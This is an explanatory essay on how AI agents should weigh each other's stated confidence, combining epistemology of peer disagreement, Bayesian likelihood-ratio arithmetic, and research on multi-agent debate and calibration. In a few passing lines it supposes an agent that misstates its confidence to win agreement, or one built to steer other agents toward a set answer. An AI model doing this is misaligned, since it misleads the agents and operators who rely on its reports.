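# How AI agents should update on each other's stated confidence

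## The problem and the terms needed to state it

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that plans, calls tools and carries out tasks in many steps. Agents that share a task often tell one another how confident they are in their conclusions. When another agent's confidence differs from its own, an agent has to decide whether to change its own, and by how much. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, have argued about the human version of this question for about twenty years. Economists have studied it mathematically since the 1970s, and computer scientists have run experiments on it with language models since 2023.

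Suppose a company's website has gone down and two agents are looking for the cause. Agent A has read the logs and gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that a recent software change caused the outage. Agent B then reports 0.7. In everyday speech they hardly disagree, since both think the change is probably to blame, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) uses the word for any difference in confidence. The difference can matter, because an engineer might undo the change at 0.8 but wait at 0.7. The problem is to decide what probability A should give the claim after hearing B's report.

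Suppose A's confidence is 0.8 and B reports 0.7. The right answer for A may still be 0.8, or it may be 0.51 or 0.90 rather than the obvious compromise of 0.75, depending on facts about B that A can't learn from the 0.7 alone. Most of the difficulty lies in finding out which answer is right.

### Credence and stated confidence

An agent's *credence* is the probability it actually gives to a claim. Its *stated confidence* is the number it reports to other agents, which may differ from its credence. B might have a credence of 0.55 but state 0.7 because its training rewarded confident answers, or because it benefits if A agrees. A sees only the stated figure. An agent's *initial confidence* is what it states before hearing from any other agent. If B's initial confidence was 0.4, and it then heard A's 0.8 and reported 0.7, part of that 0.7 comes from A's own opinion. A would count that opinion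 twice if it treated the 0.7 as independent evidence.

Philosophers dispute whether a language model has beliefs at all. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges the dispute but doesn't need to settle it, because it defines an epistemic agent by what it does. Such an agent pursues goals to do with knowledge without sustained human input and shapes the information that others rely on. We can define credence by behavior too. If A would recommend undoing the change at some stakes and not at others, those choices determine a probability we can reason about, whatever goes on inside the model.

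*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey with a core of 120 papers, describes two common ways to get a confidence number from an agent such as B. One is to ask the model how sure it is ("verbalized" confidence). The other is to ask it the same question many times and measure how much the answers agree. If B blames the software change in 14 out of 20 runs, the second method also gives 0.7, but this measures how consistent B's answer is, and a consistent answer can still be wrong.

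*Calibration* is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often its claims are true. B is calibrated at 0.7 if seven in ten of the claims it makes with 0.7 confidence turn out true. A should not assume that B is calibrated. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

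### One update, with numbers

An *update rule* is the procedure by which an agent turns its own credence and others' reports into a new credence. "Ignore everyone" is an update rule, and so is "believe whatever B believes". Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls an advisor whom one follows in that second way an expert. If H is the claim about the outage, A treats B as an expert when

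P(H | B's credence in H is 0.7) = 0.7,

and likewise for every other credence B might have. This makes sense only if B knows everything A knows. If A has read a log that B has not, but trusts B's judgment completely, A should adopt the credence that B would have after reading that log too; Elga calls such an advisor a guru. He thinks that both kinds are rare, since a forecaster who predicted a rain of eggplants would lose her standing at once. Almost all real cases call for partial deference, and that needs some arithmetic.

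The arithmetic is easiest in *odds*, the probability p divided by 1 minus p. *Log-odds* here are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.89 | 8 | 2.08 |

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, then takes one line:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

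The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable B's report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose A's records of earlier outages show that B reported a confidence of about 0.7 in 30% of those caused by a software change and in 15% of those with some other cause. The ratio is 0.30 / 0.15 = 2. A starts at odds of 4 and multiplies by 2 to get odds of 8, or a probability of 8/9 (0.89). In log-odds, the multiplication becomes addition: 1.39 + 0.69 = 2.08.

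So A hears a figure lower than its own and becomes more confident. This is reasonable because B's 0.7 is additional evidence pointing to the software change, even though B is less confident than A. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) call this effect synergy, where reports support one another and the result is higher than any single agent's initial figure. They consider it an advantage of their own update rules over rules that don't allow synergy.

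A different record for B would change the result. If B reports 0.7 equally often whatever the cause, the likelihood ratio is 1 and A stays at 0.8. If B reports 0.7 half as often when a software change is the cause as when it is not, the ratio is 1/2, A's odds fall from 4 to 2, and its credence drops to 0.67. In every case, the ratio has to measure what B's report adds to what A already knows. If B read the same log in the same way, its report mostly repeats evidence A already has, and the true ratio is close to 1 however good B's record is.

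Calibration alone does not determine the ratio either. If software changes cause 70% of all outages at this company and B reports 0.7 every time without opening a log, B is perfectly calibrated, but its reports give A no evidence about the cause of any particular outage.

What A needs, besides B's calibration, is the place B started from. Agents have a *common prior* when they all hold the same probabilities before any of them receives private evidence. With a common prior A can work backwards from B's report to the strength of B's evidence. Let both agents reason correctly, and let their private evidence be independent once the cause of the outage is fixed:

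- If both started at 0.5 (odds of 1), B's evidence multiplied its odds by 2.33. A multiplies its own 4 by the same factor and reaches 0.90.
- If both started at 0.7, B's evidence left B where it was, and A stays at 0.8.
- If both started at 0.9 (odds of 9), B's evidence cut its odds to about a quarter of what they were. A's odds fall to 1.04, which is a credence of 0.51.

The report is 0.7 each time. Whenever A receives only a number, it learns an opinion without the evidence behind it. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) addresses how to revise one's beliefs in that situation.

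The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that agents cannot disagree if they have a common prior, update by Bayes' rule and have common knowledge of each other's opinions. But a common prior is a strong assumption. *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (Kelly, 2006) points out that it requires the agents to agree already on what any piece of evidence would show. Two people rarely meet that condition, and two language models from different companies may not either.

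### Peers, and the two positions on disagreement

Philosophers have mostly studied the case of *epistemic peers*, agents who have the same evidence and are about equally reliable in judging it. Kelly requires peers to be equally familiar with the evidence and arguments on the question, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. B is A's peer if both have read the same logs and neither is the better diagnostician. If B has also seen a deployment history that A never opened, B is better informed, and Kelly expects any plausible view to grant that A has an ordinary reason to defer.

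Elga instead says that A counts B as a peer on a claim if A thinks that, should they disagree about it, each is equally likely to be mistaken. B can meet the earlier definition without meeting Elga's. For example, A may regard B as its equal in evidence and skill, but still expect B to be the one mistaken if B ever put the probability at 0.01 for an outage that began seconds after the change went live.

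*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) contains the closest precedent for A and B. Two meteorologists with equally good records study the same data and models. One puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 55%, and the other puts it at 45%. Should either change their forecast after learning the other's?

*Conciliatory updating* means moving one's credence toward that of an agent who disagrees. Elga, Christensen and Feldman were among the first to develop the position, Feldman in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*. In its best-known form, the equal weight view, A gives a peer's opinion the same weight as its own. People usually take this to mean that A should split the difference and move to 0.75.

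*Steadfast updating* means keeping one's credence despite the disagreement. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen took this position in 1996, and Kelly later defended it. On Kelly's version, once A has examined the evidence thoroughly, a peer's strong disagreement does not by itself make it irrational for A to stay at 0.8.

Neither camp is committed to a formula for combining probabilities. Elga warns that equal weight does not in general mean averaging two probabilities. Under his precise rule, A should adopt the probability it would have given the claim before studying this outage, conditional on the two agents later reaching the figures they did, under the circumstances in which they reached them. That is a Bayesian calculation from a standpoint outside the dispute, and the result may or may not be 0.75. A rule that combines several agents' probabilities into one is a *pooling formula*, and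 the plain average is the simplest.

### How language-model agents exchange views

The setting in which most experiments take place is *multi-agent debate*, a procedure in which several language-model agents answer, read each other's answers and revise over rounds. An early and influential version came from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. It runs as follows:

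1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. The program that runs the debate copies the other agents' answers, reasoning included, into each agent's prompt, and asks for an updated response that uses them.
3. Each agent writes a new answer.
4. The program repeats the exchange with the new answers for a fixed number of rounds, by which time the agents have usually settled on one answer.

Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds to limit computing costs. In one example, two agents calculate the total number of gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent first answered 225 and the other 595, which is correct. After reading the other agent's solution, the first accepted its count of rubies but kept a wrong rule for the emeralds, and changed its answer to 560. After one more exchange, it answered 595.

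These agents exchanged worked solutions, which they could check line by line, unlike a bare confidence of 0.7. A designer can have agents exchange confidence too by asking for a number in the first prompt and passing the numbers along with the answers. Each agent then has to solve A's problem as well as judge the argument.

### Where AI agents differ from two people

Much of the philosophy also applies to AI agents, but philosophers were considering two people, and AI agents differ from that case in ways that change the calculations.

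The agents may be copies of one model. Du and colleagues ran most of their debates among copies of a single ChatGPT-based model. Copies give different answers because text generation involves chance, but they learned from the same data and can share blind spots. If B is a copy of A and sees the same logs, its 0.7 is more like the result of running A again than an independent opinion.

A designer can set the rules by which AI agents update. Kelly allows that people may be unable to change how they respond to disagreement, in which case a theory of how they ought to respond could change only how they feel about it. With AI agents, the designer can put the theory in the prompt, or in code that takes both agents' stated confidence and computes the result. Even small changes to a prompt's wording matter. Du and colleagues found that they could lengthen or shorten a debate with prompts that changed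 how much a model trusted its own answer over the others'.

An agent can also answer the same question repeatedly without remembering its earlier answers, whereas a person who has said 0.7 will tend to say 0.7 again. If A can open fresh sessions with B, it can ask B the question twenty times, each in a new session, and compare the spread of answers with the confidence B states.

Agents may also meet others built by strangers, in which case A may know nothing of B's record, evidence, update rule or purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses human cases in which one person cannot tell whether the other is better or worse placed, and suggests that the right response is plausibly the same as with a known peer. That suggestion helps A less, because it concerns people who sincerely hold the views they express. B might be a *stubborn agent*, one that takes part in the exchange but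 never changes its report, or its owner might have built it to pull others toward a particular answer.

A makes its decisions in roughly this order. It first decides whether B's disagreement is evidence at all, given what A has already read. If it is, A needs to know how reliable a 0.7 from B is and how B responds to the figures it hears, and then which formula should combine that 0.7 with its own 0.8. A often will not know B's update rule and needs a way to proceed without it. If the two can talk again, A must judge how many rounds are worth having, then whether to keep its answer, reconsider it or switch. It is mostly up to the system's designer to decide how to stop others from exploiting an agent that moves toward them, and how to give B a reason to report what it actually thinks.

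## Deciding whether another agent's disagreement is evidence

Christensen imagines five people splitting a dinner bill evenly, with a 20% tip. One of them works out the shares in her head and gets $43, and her friend does the same and gets $45. Over many dinners the two have usually agreed, and when they haven't, each has been right about half the time. Neither is unusually tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks the first diner should lose confidence in $43 and gain confidence in $45 until she finds them roughly equally likely.

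Christensen notes in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* that even opponents of conciliatory updating typically concede that the first diner should become much less confident in her answer when her friend gets $45. Both diners have seen the same bill, so the friend has no information that the first diner lacks. The friend's answer is still evidence, because people make mistakes in mental arithmetic and a second calculation checks the first.

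### The argument for moving

Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, gives numbers for a similar case. Two copy-editors count the mistakes in the same texts. Out of every 100 texts, they agree and are right on 80, agree and are wrong on 10, and disagree on 10, with each of them right on 5 of those. Each editor is therefore right on 85. (Justin puts an editor's starting confidence at 0.8, which leaves out the 5 texts where she is right and her colleague is wrong.) When an editor learns that her colleague disagrees, she knows the text is one of the 10 they disagree on, so her chance of being right falls from 0.85 to 0.5. If her colleague agrees, it rises to 80/90, or about 0.89.

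The equal weight view applies the same reasoning to every dispute between epistemic peers. Elga defends it by asking what would happen if peers could favor their own opinions. Two peers independently judge the winners of many horse races, then compare notes without ever learning the results. Suppose one of them is entitled to be 70% confident that she is right each time they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about 70 and would conclude that she is the better judge. Elga finds this absurd, since the judge has only compared her answers with someone else's. The conclusion would be just as absurd if she really were the better judge, because comparing notes gave her no way to find that out.

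An AI agent with a long memory could make this mistake on a large scale. If A counted most of its disagreements with B as B's errors, its estimate of its own reliability would rise for months, even if no one confirmed the cause of any outage.

### What A may hold against B

A could also refuse to change its confidence by reasoning that the software change caused the outage and B is less sure of this, so B must be mistaken. Christensen rules this out with the *independence principle*, which says that A must not use the reasoning behind its own opinion of a claim to judge how much B's opinion of that claim is worth. Without such a rule, a novice could dismiss any number of experts simply because they disagreed with him.

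The principle lets A use other facts about B, such as whether B's copy of the log was incomplete. Elga's example is a friend who can't think clearly in hot weather. If you were 80% confident beforehand that she would be the mistaken one in a disagreement in hot weather, you should be 80% confident that she is mistaken when one happens.

Christensen thinks the principle allows an agent to ignore a ridiculous opinion, though it may seem to forbid this. Suppose the friend at dinner announces that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. The first diner can ignore this answer because she has compared her own with the total, a check that rarely fails, and has good reason to think her friend has not. She can recognize this difference between their methods without relying on her own sum. Elga's rule gives the same result, since before doing any arithmetic she would have thought herself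 more likely to be right if the other answer struck her as insane.

High confidence alone would not be enough to dismiss another agent's disagreement. Christensen imagines a lottery with a million tickets, where each ticket carries three numbers and their sum is the entry. You add up the numbers on your friend's ticket, see that the total doesn't match the winning entry, and are all but certain that she has lost. Then she adds them up and says that she has won. Unless she is joking, your confidence should drop a long way, because one of you has added wrongly and you are no better at addition than she is. An agent that starts with 0.99 confidence is in the same position if that confidence depends on a step the other agent performs equally well.

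A peer's lower figure can raise an agent's confidence, as in the earlier calculation, even when the peer has no new evidence. In another of Christensen's examples, you start out nearly certain, scale back to 0.92 because you sometimes make mistakes, and then learn that a peer has reached 0.91 in much the same way. Her figure is a reason to think you made no mistake this time, so you should go above 0.92. Whether B's 0.7 should raise or lower A's 0.8 similarly depends on how B reached it. If both agents found the logs convincing and then allowed for error, B's report removes some of A's reason for caution. If B read the same lines as A and found them weaker, A has a reason to lower its figure.

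### Kelly's objections

Kelly rejects the equal weight view because he thinks it lets opinions about the evidence crowd out the evidence itself. Under his alternative, the *total evidence view*, what an agent should believe after a disagreement depends on both the original evidence and how each party judged it.

Christensen retells two of Kelly's cases. In the first, the evidence supports a credence of 0.2, but one peer arrives at 0.2 and the other at 0.8. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.5. Kelly finds it implausible that reason requires equally large concessions from them when only one of them read the evidence correctly. In the second, the evidence again supports 0.2, but the peers arrive at 0.7 and 0.9 and settle on 0.8. Kelly doubts that splitting the difference is enough to make their new credence rational. If the logs support 0.2 for the software change, A and B cannot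 make 0.75 reasonable by compromising on it.

Christensen accepts much of this. He agrees that the two peers at 0.8 are not rational, but denies that conciliatory updating implies they are. The rule covers how an agent should respond to one piece of evidence, the disagreement, and an agent can respond correctly to that while being wrong about everything else. He thinks Right should go to 0.5, because she has met with misleading evidence and it is not irrational to respect evidence that happens to mislead.

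Christensen also considers a third party who has read the same evidence, regards Right and Wrong as peers, and hears both opinions. He thinks she should end up below 0.5, because she reads the evidence as supporting 0.2 and has one peer who agrees with her and one who doesn't. Right has only a peer who disagrees, since her own conclusion can't serve as a check on itself. So a coordinating program that reads the agents' logs should not automatically adopt their compromise, nor should they automatically adopt its estimate.

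Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, raises another objection, which applies to a gap as small as that between 0.8 and 0.7. More than one credence may be reasonable on the same evidence. If my credence is 0.7, yours is slightly lower, and each of us already accepted that the other's would be reasonable, it is unclear why either of us should change it. A defender of equal weight can answer that each body of evidence supports exactly one credence, but Kelly considers that view extreme, and many philosophers agree with him.

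Christensen replies with an example of two doctors who weigh the same symptoms differently. One gives 65% to theory A and 35% to theory B, and the other gives the reverse. The treatment for theory A is excruciating. The first doctor can hardly prescribe it while admitting that the evidence supports her colleague's 35% just as well as her own 65%. If she thinks her colleague generally weighs symptoms as accurately as she does, she has no reason to expect to be more accurate in this case. This seems right to me for agents too, because their operators want accurate answers and have little use for a number that the evidence merely permits.

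Kelly is right that the agent who read the logs correctly is in a better position, but it is hard to turn this into a rule that agents can follow. If A and B are both told to "stay if you reasoned correctly," each will think that it should stay. Chaturvedi and Kashyap argue in *Conciliation without Command* that Kelly's own view needs something like the independence principle. If the evidence logically entails a conclusion, an agent that may rely on its own proof never has a reason to yield to a peer, yet Kelly thinks that it sometimes should. A can reread the log, and if it finds the line that B misread, it has better evidence than its first impression.

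### Justin's defence

Justin divides conciliatory updating into four parts: a definition of peers, the independence principle, equal weight, and the claim that evidence of an agent's own unreliability should change its belief about the matter itself.

Justin defends a narrower independence principle than Christensen's. An editor, Rory, has just read a long article about the Black Death when a colleague, Max, tells her that it never happened. She regards Max as her peer on common historical knowledge. If she has to set aside everything she knows about the plague, it seems she must take him seriously. Christensen would say she has an independent reason to discount such a strange opinion, because it is probably a joke or a sign that something else is wrong. Under Justin's principle, she sets aside only what the disagreement calls into question, which is the common knowledge on which she and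 Max are peers, so she can still use the article.

This works for the case described, but Justin acknowledges that it leaves questions open. If Max had read the same article and understood it as well as Rory does, Rory could no longer appeal to it, and the original problem would return. The narrower principle is more useful to AI agents, because a program can often record exactly which agent read what. If A and B are peers at reading server logs and only A has seen the deployment history, A doesn't have to set that history aside.

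Justin also answers the philosopher David Enoch, who thinks that nobody can step outside their own point of view. In Enoch's view, A should become less confident in the claim and in both agents' reliability, but especially in B's. Justin objects that this counts one disagreement twice, once as a sign that A may be wrong and once as a sign that B is. Enoch's argument is also weaker for software, because a designer who writes the update rules for both agents is not limited to A's point of view and has no reason to make each agent lower its opinion of the other.

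The last of the four claims is the most controversial, and Justin doesn't try to prove it. He observes that it concerns far more than disagreement. For example, a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel, then learns that she is at an altitude where lack of oxygen may be impairing her reasoning without her noticing. Pilots in that state get such calculations right only half the time. Should she fly on because hers still looks convincing? Justin concludes only that if this kind of evidence should change beliefs at all, conciliatory updating probably follows. I readily accept that condition for an agent at work, because few operators would want one that kept reporting 0.8 confidence after learning its log was corrupted.

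### Whether language models can disagree at all

All these arguments concern people. Konigsberg argues in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?* that they don't apply to agents built on language models, because the models only appear to disagree.

Konigsberg starts from Aumann's theorem, in which a difference of opinion between ideal reasoners with a common prior is always a sign that one knows something the other does not. He then argues that language models fail to meet its conditions in two ways:

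- **They have no beliefs.** A model produces text by sampling from a probability distribution over strings of words. It may write that the chance of rain is 70% because those words are a likely continuation of the prompt, without having assigned 0.7 to rain. When it "changes its mind" in a debate, the program has given it a new input, and it has produced a new output.
- **They have no private information.** Two copies of a model with the same prompt have the same material to go on, and differ only because of chance. Two different models differ in how they turn inputs into outputs, which is a difference in construction. Neither has observed anything about the outage that the other has missed.

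Konigsberg calls the result *pseudo-disagreement*. On his account, when A learns that B gave a different answer, it learns something about B's distribution of outputs but nothing about what caused the outage. Agreement is equally uninformative, since models with similar training tend to say similar things whether or not they are true. He does allow that taking more samples gives a better chance of finding a correct answer that the model rarely produces, and that a wide spread of answers suggests the question is hard or badly worded.

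I think the argument about beliefs fails, and Konigsberg's own comparison shows why. He answers the objection that models contain internal representations of what is true by saying that a thermometer tracks temperature without believing that it's cold. But people rely on thermometers. Kelly, who rejects the equal weight view, says that when two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, we should treat the readings as equally strong evidence, and his reasoning doesn't depend on thermometers having beliefs.

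Suppose an instrument with no beliefs gives the right verdict on 70% of outages, both when a software change is the cause and when it isn't, and that its errors are independent of A's evidence given the true cause. A verdict that the change caused the outage has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33, so it raises A's odds from 4 to 9.33 and A's credence from 0.8 to 0.90. The opposite verdict lowers A's odds to 1.71 and A's credence to 0.63. The verdict is a fact about the instrument, as Konigsberg would say, but it is also evidence about the outage, because the instrument is more likely to give either verdict when it is true.

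Chaturvedi and Kashyap reach a similar conclusion without discussing language models. They argue against the philosopher Fabienne Peter, who holds that peers must take one another seriously because they are accountable to each other. They reply that you should lose confidence on learning that an equally reliable colleague, now dead, examined the same question and reached the opposite answer, even though he can't hold you to account. They also compare a logician who meets a dissenting peer with one who learns that she has taken a drug that cuts her accuracy to 50%. Both start with 0.9 confidence and should drop to 0.5, although nobody has disagreed with the second logician.

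The argument about private information has a different flaw. Aumann's agents never make mistakes in reasoning, so in his theorem only private information can make their beliefs differ. The diners had no private information either, but the $45 was still evidence because one of them had made a mistake. Language models make mistakes too, and a second model can expose them. Agents with tools may also have private information, for example if B has queried a database that A can't reach.

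Konigsberg concedes part of the point in the second permitted use. If a wide spread of answers means that the question is hard, A has learned that its own answer is less likely to be right and should lower its confidence.

His argument is stronger for debates in which a designer assigns the sides. An agent told to argue against the software change will do so whatever caused the outage, so the fact that it disagrees has a likelihood ratio of 1. Its arguments may still be worth checking. He is also right that repeated answers from one model can look like more evidence than they are.

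### What a second answer is worth

Konigsberg's conclusion holds exactly when A already knows how a model's answers to a question are distributed. Suppose A has asked the model the question 1,000 times, and about 900 of the answers named the software change as the cause. On the next run the model names a failed disk. The chance of an answer other than the software change was about one in ten whatever the real cause, so A learns nothing new from this one. The 1,000 answers may have been informative, but A has already taken them into account.

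The next sample is informative if A doesn't know the distribution. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on three-quarters of questions and 10% of the time on the rest, so it is right 70% of the time overall. A starts at 0.5 and can't tell which kind of question this is.

The model's first answer is that the software change is the cause, and A moves to 0.70. If a second answer from the same model agrees, A moves only to 0.74. Even a thousand answers that favored the change nine to one would take A no higher than 0.75, because there would still be a one-in-four chance that the model reliably gets this question wrong. More samples show A what the model tends to answer, but they can't correct the model's consistent errors.

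A different model can correct some of them. Suppose it is also right 70% of the time, but it and the first model are both wrong on only 15% of questions. If both blame the change, A's credence that the change is to blame moves to 0.79. The table gives A's credence for different amounts of overlap, assuming the overlap is the same whether or not the change is to blame.

| Questions that both answers get wrong | Likelihood ratio if both blame the change | A's credence, starting from 0.5 | How often the answers differ |
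|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (errors always coincide) | 2.33 | 0.70 | never |
| 21% (two samples from the model above) | 2.90 | 0.74 | 18% |
| 15% (a different model) | 3.67 | 0.79 | 30% |
| 9% (errors independent) | 5.44 | 0.84 | 42% |

Overlap between errors reduces the value of agreement but not of disagreement. If the second answer contradicts the first, A goes back to 0.5 in every row where that can happen, because the two answers are equally reliable and cancel out. Heavy overlap makes contradictions rare, but each one matters as much as it would between independent models.

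Konigsberg expects models with overlapping training data to give similar outputs, but he doesn't measure how often they make the same errors. A company can find out which row applies to its own agents by giving both models the records of past outages whose causes engineers have confirmed. If each model is wrong on 300 cases out of 1,000, independent errors would leave about 90 cases that both get wrong. A count near 300 would mean the second model's agreement adds almost no evidence. The test should use the kind of case the agents will handle, since two models might share few errors in arithmetic and many in reading logs.

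### A checklist for A

Before giving weight to B's report, A or its designer should check four things:

- **Same model?** If B is a copy of A with the same prompt, treat its answer as another sample. Once A knows the spread of answers, further samples add nothing.
- **Same evidence?** If B has read something that A hasn't, its report carries information about that material. If they have read the same things, it is only a check on A's reasoning.
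- **Same training?** Different names don't guarantee different errors. Use a measured overlap if there is one, and otherwise give agreement between similarly trained models little extra weight.
- **Same tools?** If both agents get their timestamps from a monitoring service whose clock is wrong, both may blame the wrong change, however different the models are.

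## Measuring what agents' stated confidence is worth and how they respond to it

Agent A should interpret agent B's stated confidence by checking how often B was right when it stated the same confidence before. Suppose B was 0.9 confident that a software change had caused each of 100 past outages, and engineers later confirmed that cause in 70 of them. A should then read B's next 0.9 as 0.7, which lowers the odds from 9:1 to about 2.33:1.

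Doing the same for every level of confidence produces a *calibration curve*, which shows how often B has been right at each level. A designer can build one in four steps:

1. Collect B's past answers, with the confidence B stated before it heard from any other agent.
2. Keep the answers that someone has since checked by independent means, such as engineers who reproduced the fault.
3. Group them by stated confidence, for example 0.6 to 0.7, 0.7 to 0.8 and so on.
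4. Work out the share of right answers in each group.

The groups can also be words. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives a model ten phrases to choose from, ranging from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). If B is right 58% of the time when it picks "Very good chance", A should use 0.58, whatever range the designer intended for the phrase.

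The curve also gives A the likelihood ratio it needs for its own update:

likelihood ratio = recalibrated odds / odds of the claim across all outages in the record.

If software changes caused half of those outages, B's 0.9 has a likelihood ratio of 2.33 / 1. If B's evidence is also independent of A's, A's odds rise from 4 to 9.33 and its credence from 0.8 to 0.90. If A had taken the 0.9 at face value, its credence would have risen to 0.97. If software changes caused 70% of those outages, the ratio is 1 and A stays at 0.8.

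### Which curve to fit, and how much data it takes

Grouping answers this way is called histogram binning. The alternative is to fit a smooth curve through all the answers at once. Lin and Hooi (2025) tried both in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*. For the curve, they used Platt scaling, which multiplies the stated score by one fitted number, adds another, and converts the resulting log-odds into a probability.

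Lin and Hooi paired GPT-4o-mini with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4, passed the recalibrated scores between the two models during debates, and measured the accuracy of the final answers. Two pairs, four sets of questions and two ways of obtaining a confidence score gave 16 comparisons. Platt scaling led to higher accuracy than binning in all 16, though sometimes by only a tenth of a percentage point. The largest gap was on a set of hard arithmetic problems, where GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 reached 73.0% accuracy with Platt scaling and 67.5% with binning. Binning may have done worse because it gives many different scores the same value, and Lin and Hooi's system broke ties at random.

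*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) uses beta calibration, which fits a curve with three parameters. In its simplest form, the curve multiplies the stated log-odds by a constant. A constant of 0.39 turns 0.9 into 0.7. If B's overconfidence follows this pattern, the 0.7 that A heard corresponds to 0.58, only a little better than a coin toss.

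Binning needs a lot of data because each group must contain enough cases to give a reliable estimate by itself. The table shows how precisely A can estimate how often B is right when B states 0.9 confidence, if B was right in 70% of past cases at that level. The ranges are standard 95% intervals.

| Past reports of 0.9 | Right | Range for the true rate | Range for the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 0.48 to 0.85 | 0.9 to 5.9 |
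| 100 | 70 | 0.60 to 0.78 | 1.5 to 3.6 |
| 400 | 280 | 0.65 to 0.74 | 1.9 to 2.9 |

With 20 cases, A can't tell whether B's 0.9 is strong evidence or no evidence. About 100 cases per group is a reasonable minimum, so a curve with ten groups needs 1,000. Few companies have had 1,000 outages with a confirmed cause. Companies can replay old outages by giving B the logs without the conclusion, as long as B hasn't already read the report on what went wrong.

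Fitting a smooth curve takes fewer answers because every answer helps to estimate the same two or three numbers. But the curve can have the wrong shape, and more data won't correct that. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, recalibrated Google's Gemma 3 12B on 40,000 questions with two possible answers. They computed log-odds from the probabilities the model assigned to each answer and divided them by one fitted constant, 3.3, which turns 0.99 into 0.80. The recalibrated confidence still differed from the share of right answers by 0.09 on average. With 40,000 questions, chance can't account for much of that difference.

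### When the questions change

A calibration curve describes B's answers to a particular mix of questions. Suppose B says 0.9 for both easy and hard outages, but is right about 80% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. If two-thirds of the outages in the record were easy, the curve maps 0.9 to 0.7. If the company then automates the easy cases and sends B only the hard ones, B will be right half the time when it says 0.9, but A will still treat it as 0.7.

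The mix can also change within a single task. Lin and colleagues measured agents' confidence at several points during long tasks and found overconfidence at late steps that was hidden when they averaged all the steps. An agent that built its curve from the pooled record would trust B too much near the end of a long investigation, when it is most likely to act on what B reports.

Continuing to check the old curve takes less data than fitting a separate curve for each kind of question, which would divide data that is already scarce. If B is still right 70% of the time when it states 0.9, then 10 or fewer right answers out of the next 20 at that confidence should happen only about 5% of the time, so a result that poor is a good reason to stop using the curve. A should also start a new record whenever B's owner replaces the underlying model, since the old answers came from a different system.

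### Confidence rises during discussion

The first step above uses the confidence B stated before it heard from anyone else, because agents tend to grow more confident as they talk, including when they are wrong.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 tasks with groups of language-model agents, usually three, five or seven per group. The agents ran on seven open-weight models, from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B. The eight datasets covered finance, medicine, ethics, coding, general knowledge and questions that require facts from several documents. On most tasks other than coding, the agents debated for up to five rounds, and each shared its answer, explanation and confidence score with the others.

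Between the first and last rounds, stated confidence rose by an average of 5.54 points out of 100 in runs that ended with the right answer and by 10.49 in runs that ended with a wrong one. The final averages were 93.10 and 89.34, so the averages before any discussion were about 88 and 79. Discussion therefore narrowed the gap between the two groups from nearly nine points to less than four. Only about half of the 7,300 runs ended with the right answer, so a typical final confidence of around 90 was far too high.

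Part of the difference between 5.54 and 10.49 may exist because agents that start at 79 have more room to rise than agents that start at 88. Debates that ended after one round also could not show a rise, and they made up 39% of the right outcomes but only 11% of the wrong ones. If the averages include these debates, the rises in debates that continued would be about 9 points for right outcomes and 12 for wrong ones, a much smaller difference. Confidence would still rise, and final confidence in wrong answers would still be high.

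Agents also became more confident after changing their answers, by 10.56 points in runs that ended right and 7.42 points in runs that ended wrong. So if B changes its answer and then reports high confidence, A has only weak evidence that B has found its mistake.

Pitre and colleagues recommend that designers not use stated confidence alone to decide which agent to trust or when to stop a debate. That seems right for the final scores, but it is too strong for the first scores, which separated right runs from wrong runs better.

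Elahi and colleagues tested how well confidence sorts right answers from wrong ones after debate, and their results were more mixed. They formed 30 pairs from 14 open models and had each pair exchange reasoning once on five benchmarks: college-level science questions, yes-or-no questions about a text, hate speech detection, and two tests of judging what position a text takes. They then discarded the least confident answers bit by bit and checked the accuracy of the rest. Using the models' self-reported confidence, ordinary debate did 1.5 to 8.4 points worse than the best single agent on four of the benchmarks and 8.4 points better on the science questions. Debate also made the answers themselves worse on those four benchmarks and better on the science questions, so changes in confidence cannot account for the whole effect.

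They also found that recalibrating each report is not enough. When they added the log-odds of two recalibrated agents, the total was too confident because the agents' errors overlapped and each had read the other's reasoning. In 118 of 120 settings, the best correction multiplied the total by a number below 1, with a median of 0.65. For A's 0.8 and B's 0.7, plain addition gives 0.90, and multiplying the total by 0.65 gives 0.81. With self-reported confidence, fitting this multiplier reduced the average gap between the system's confidence and its accuracy from 0.112 to 0.063.

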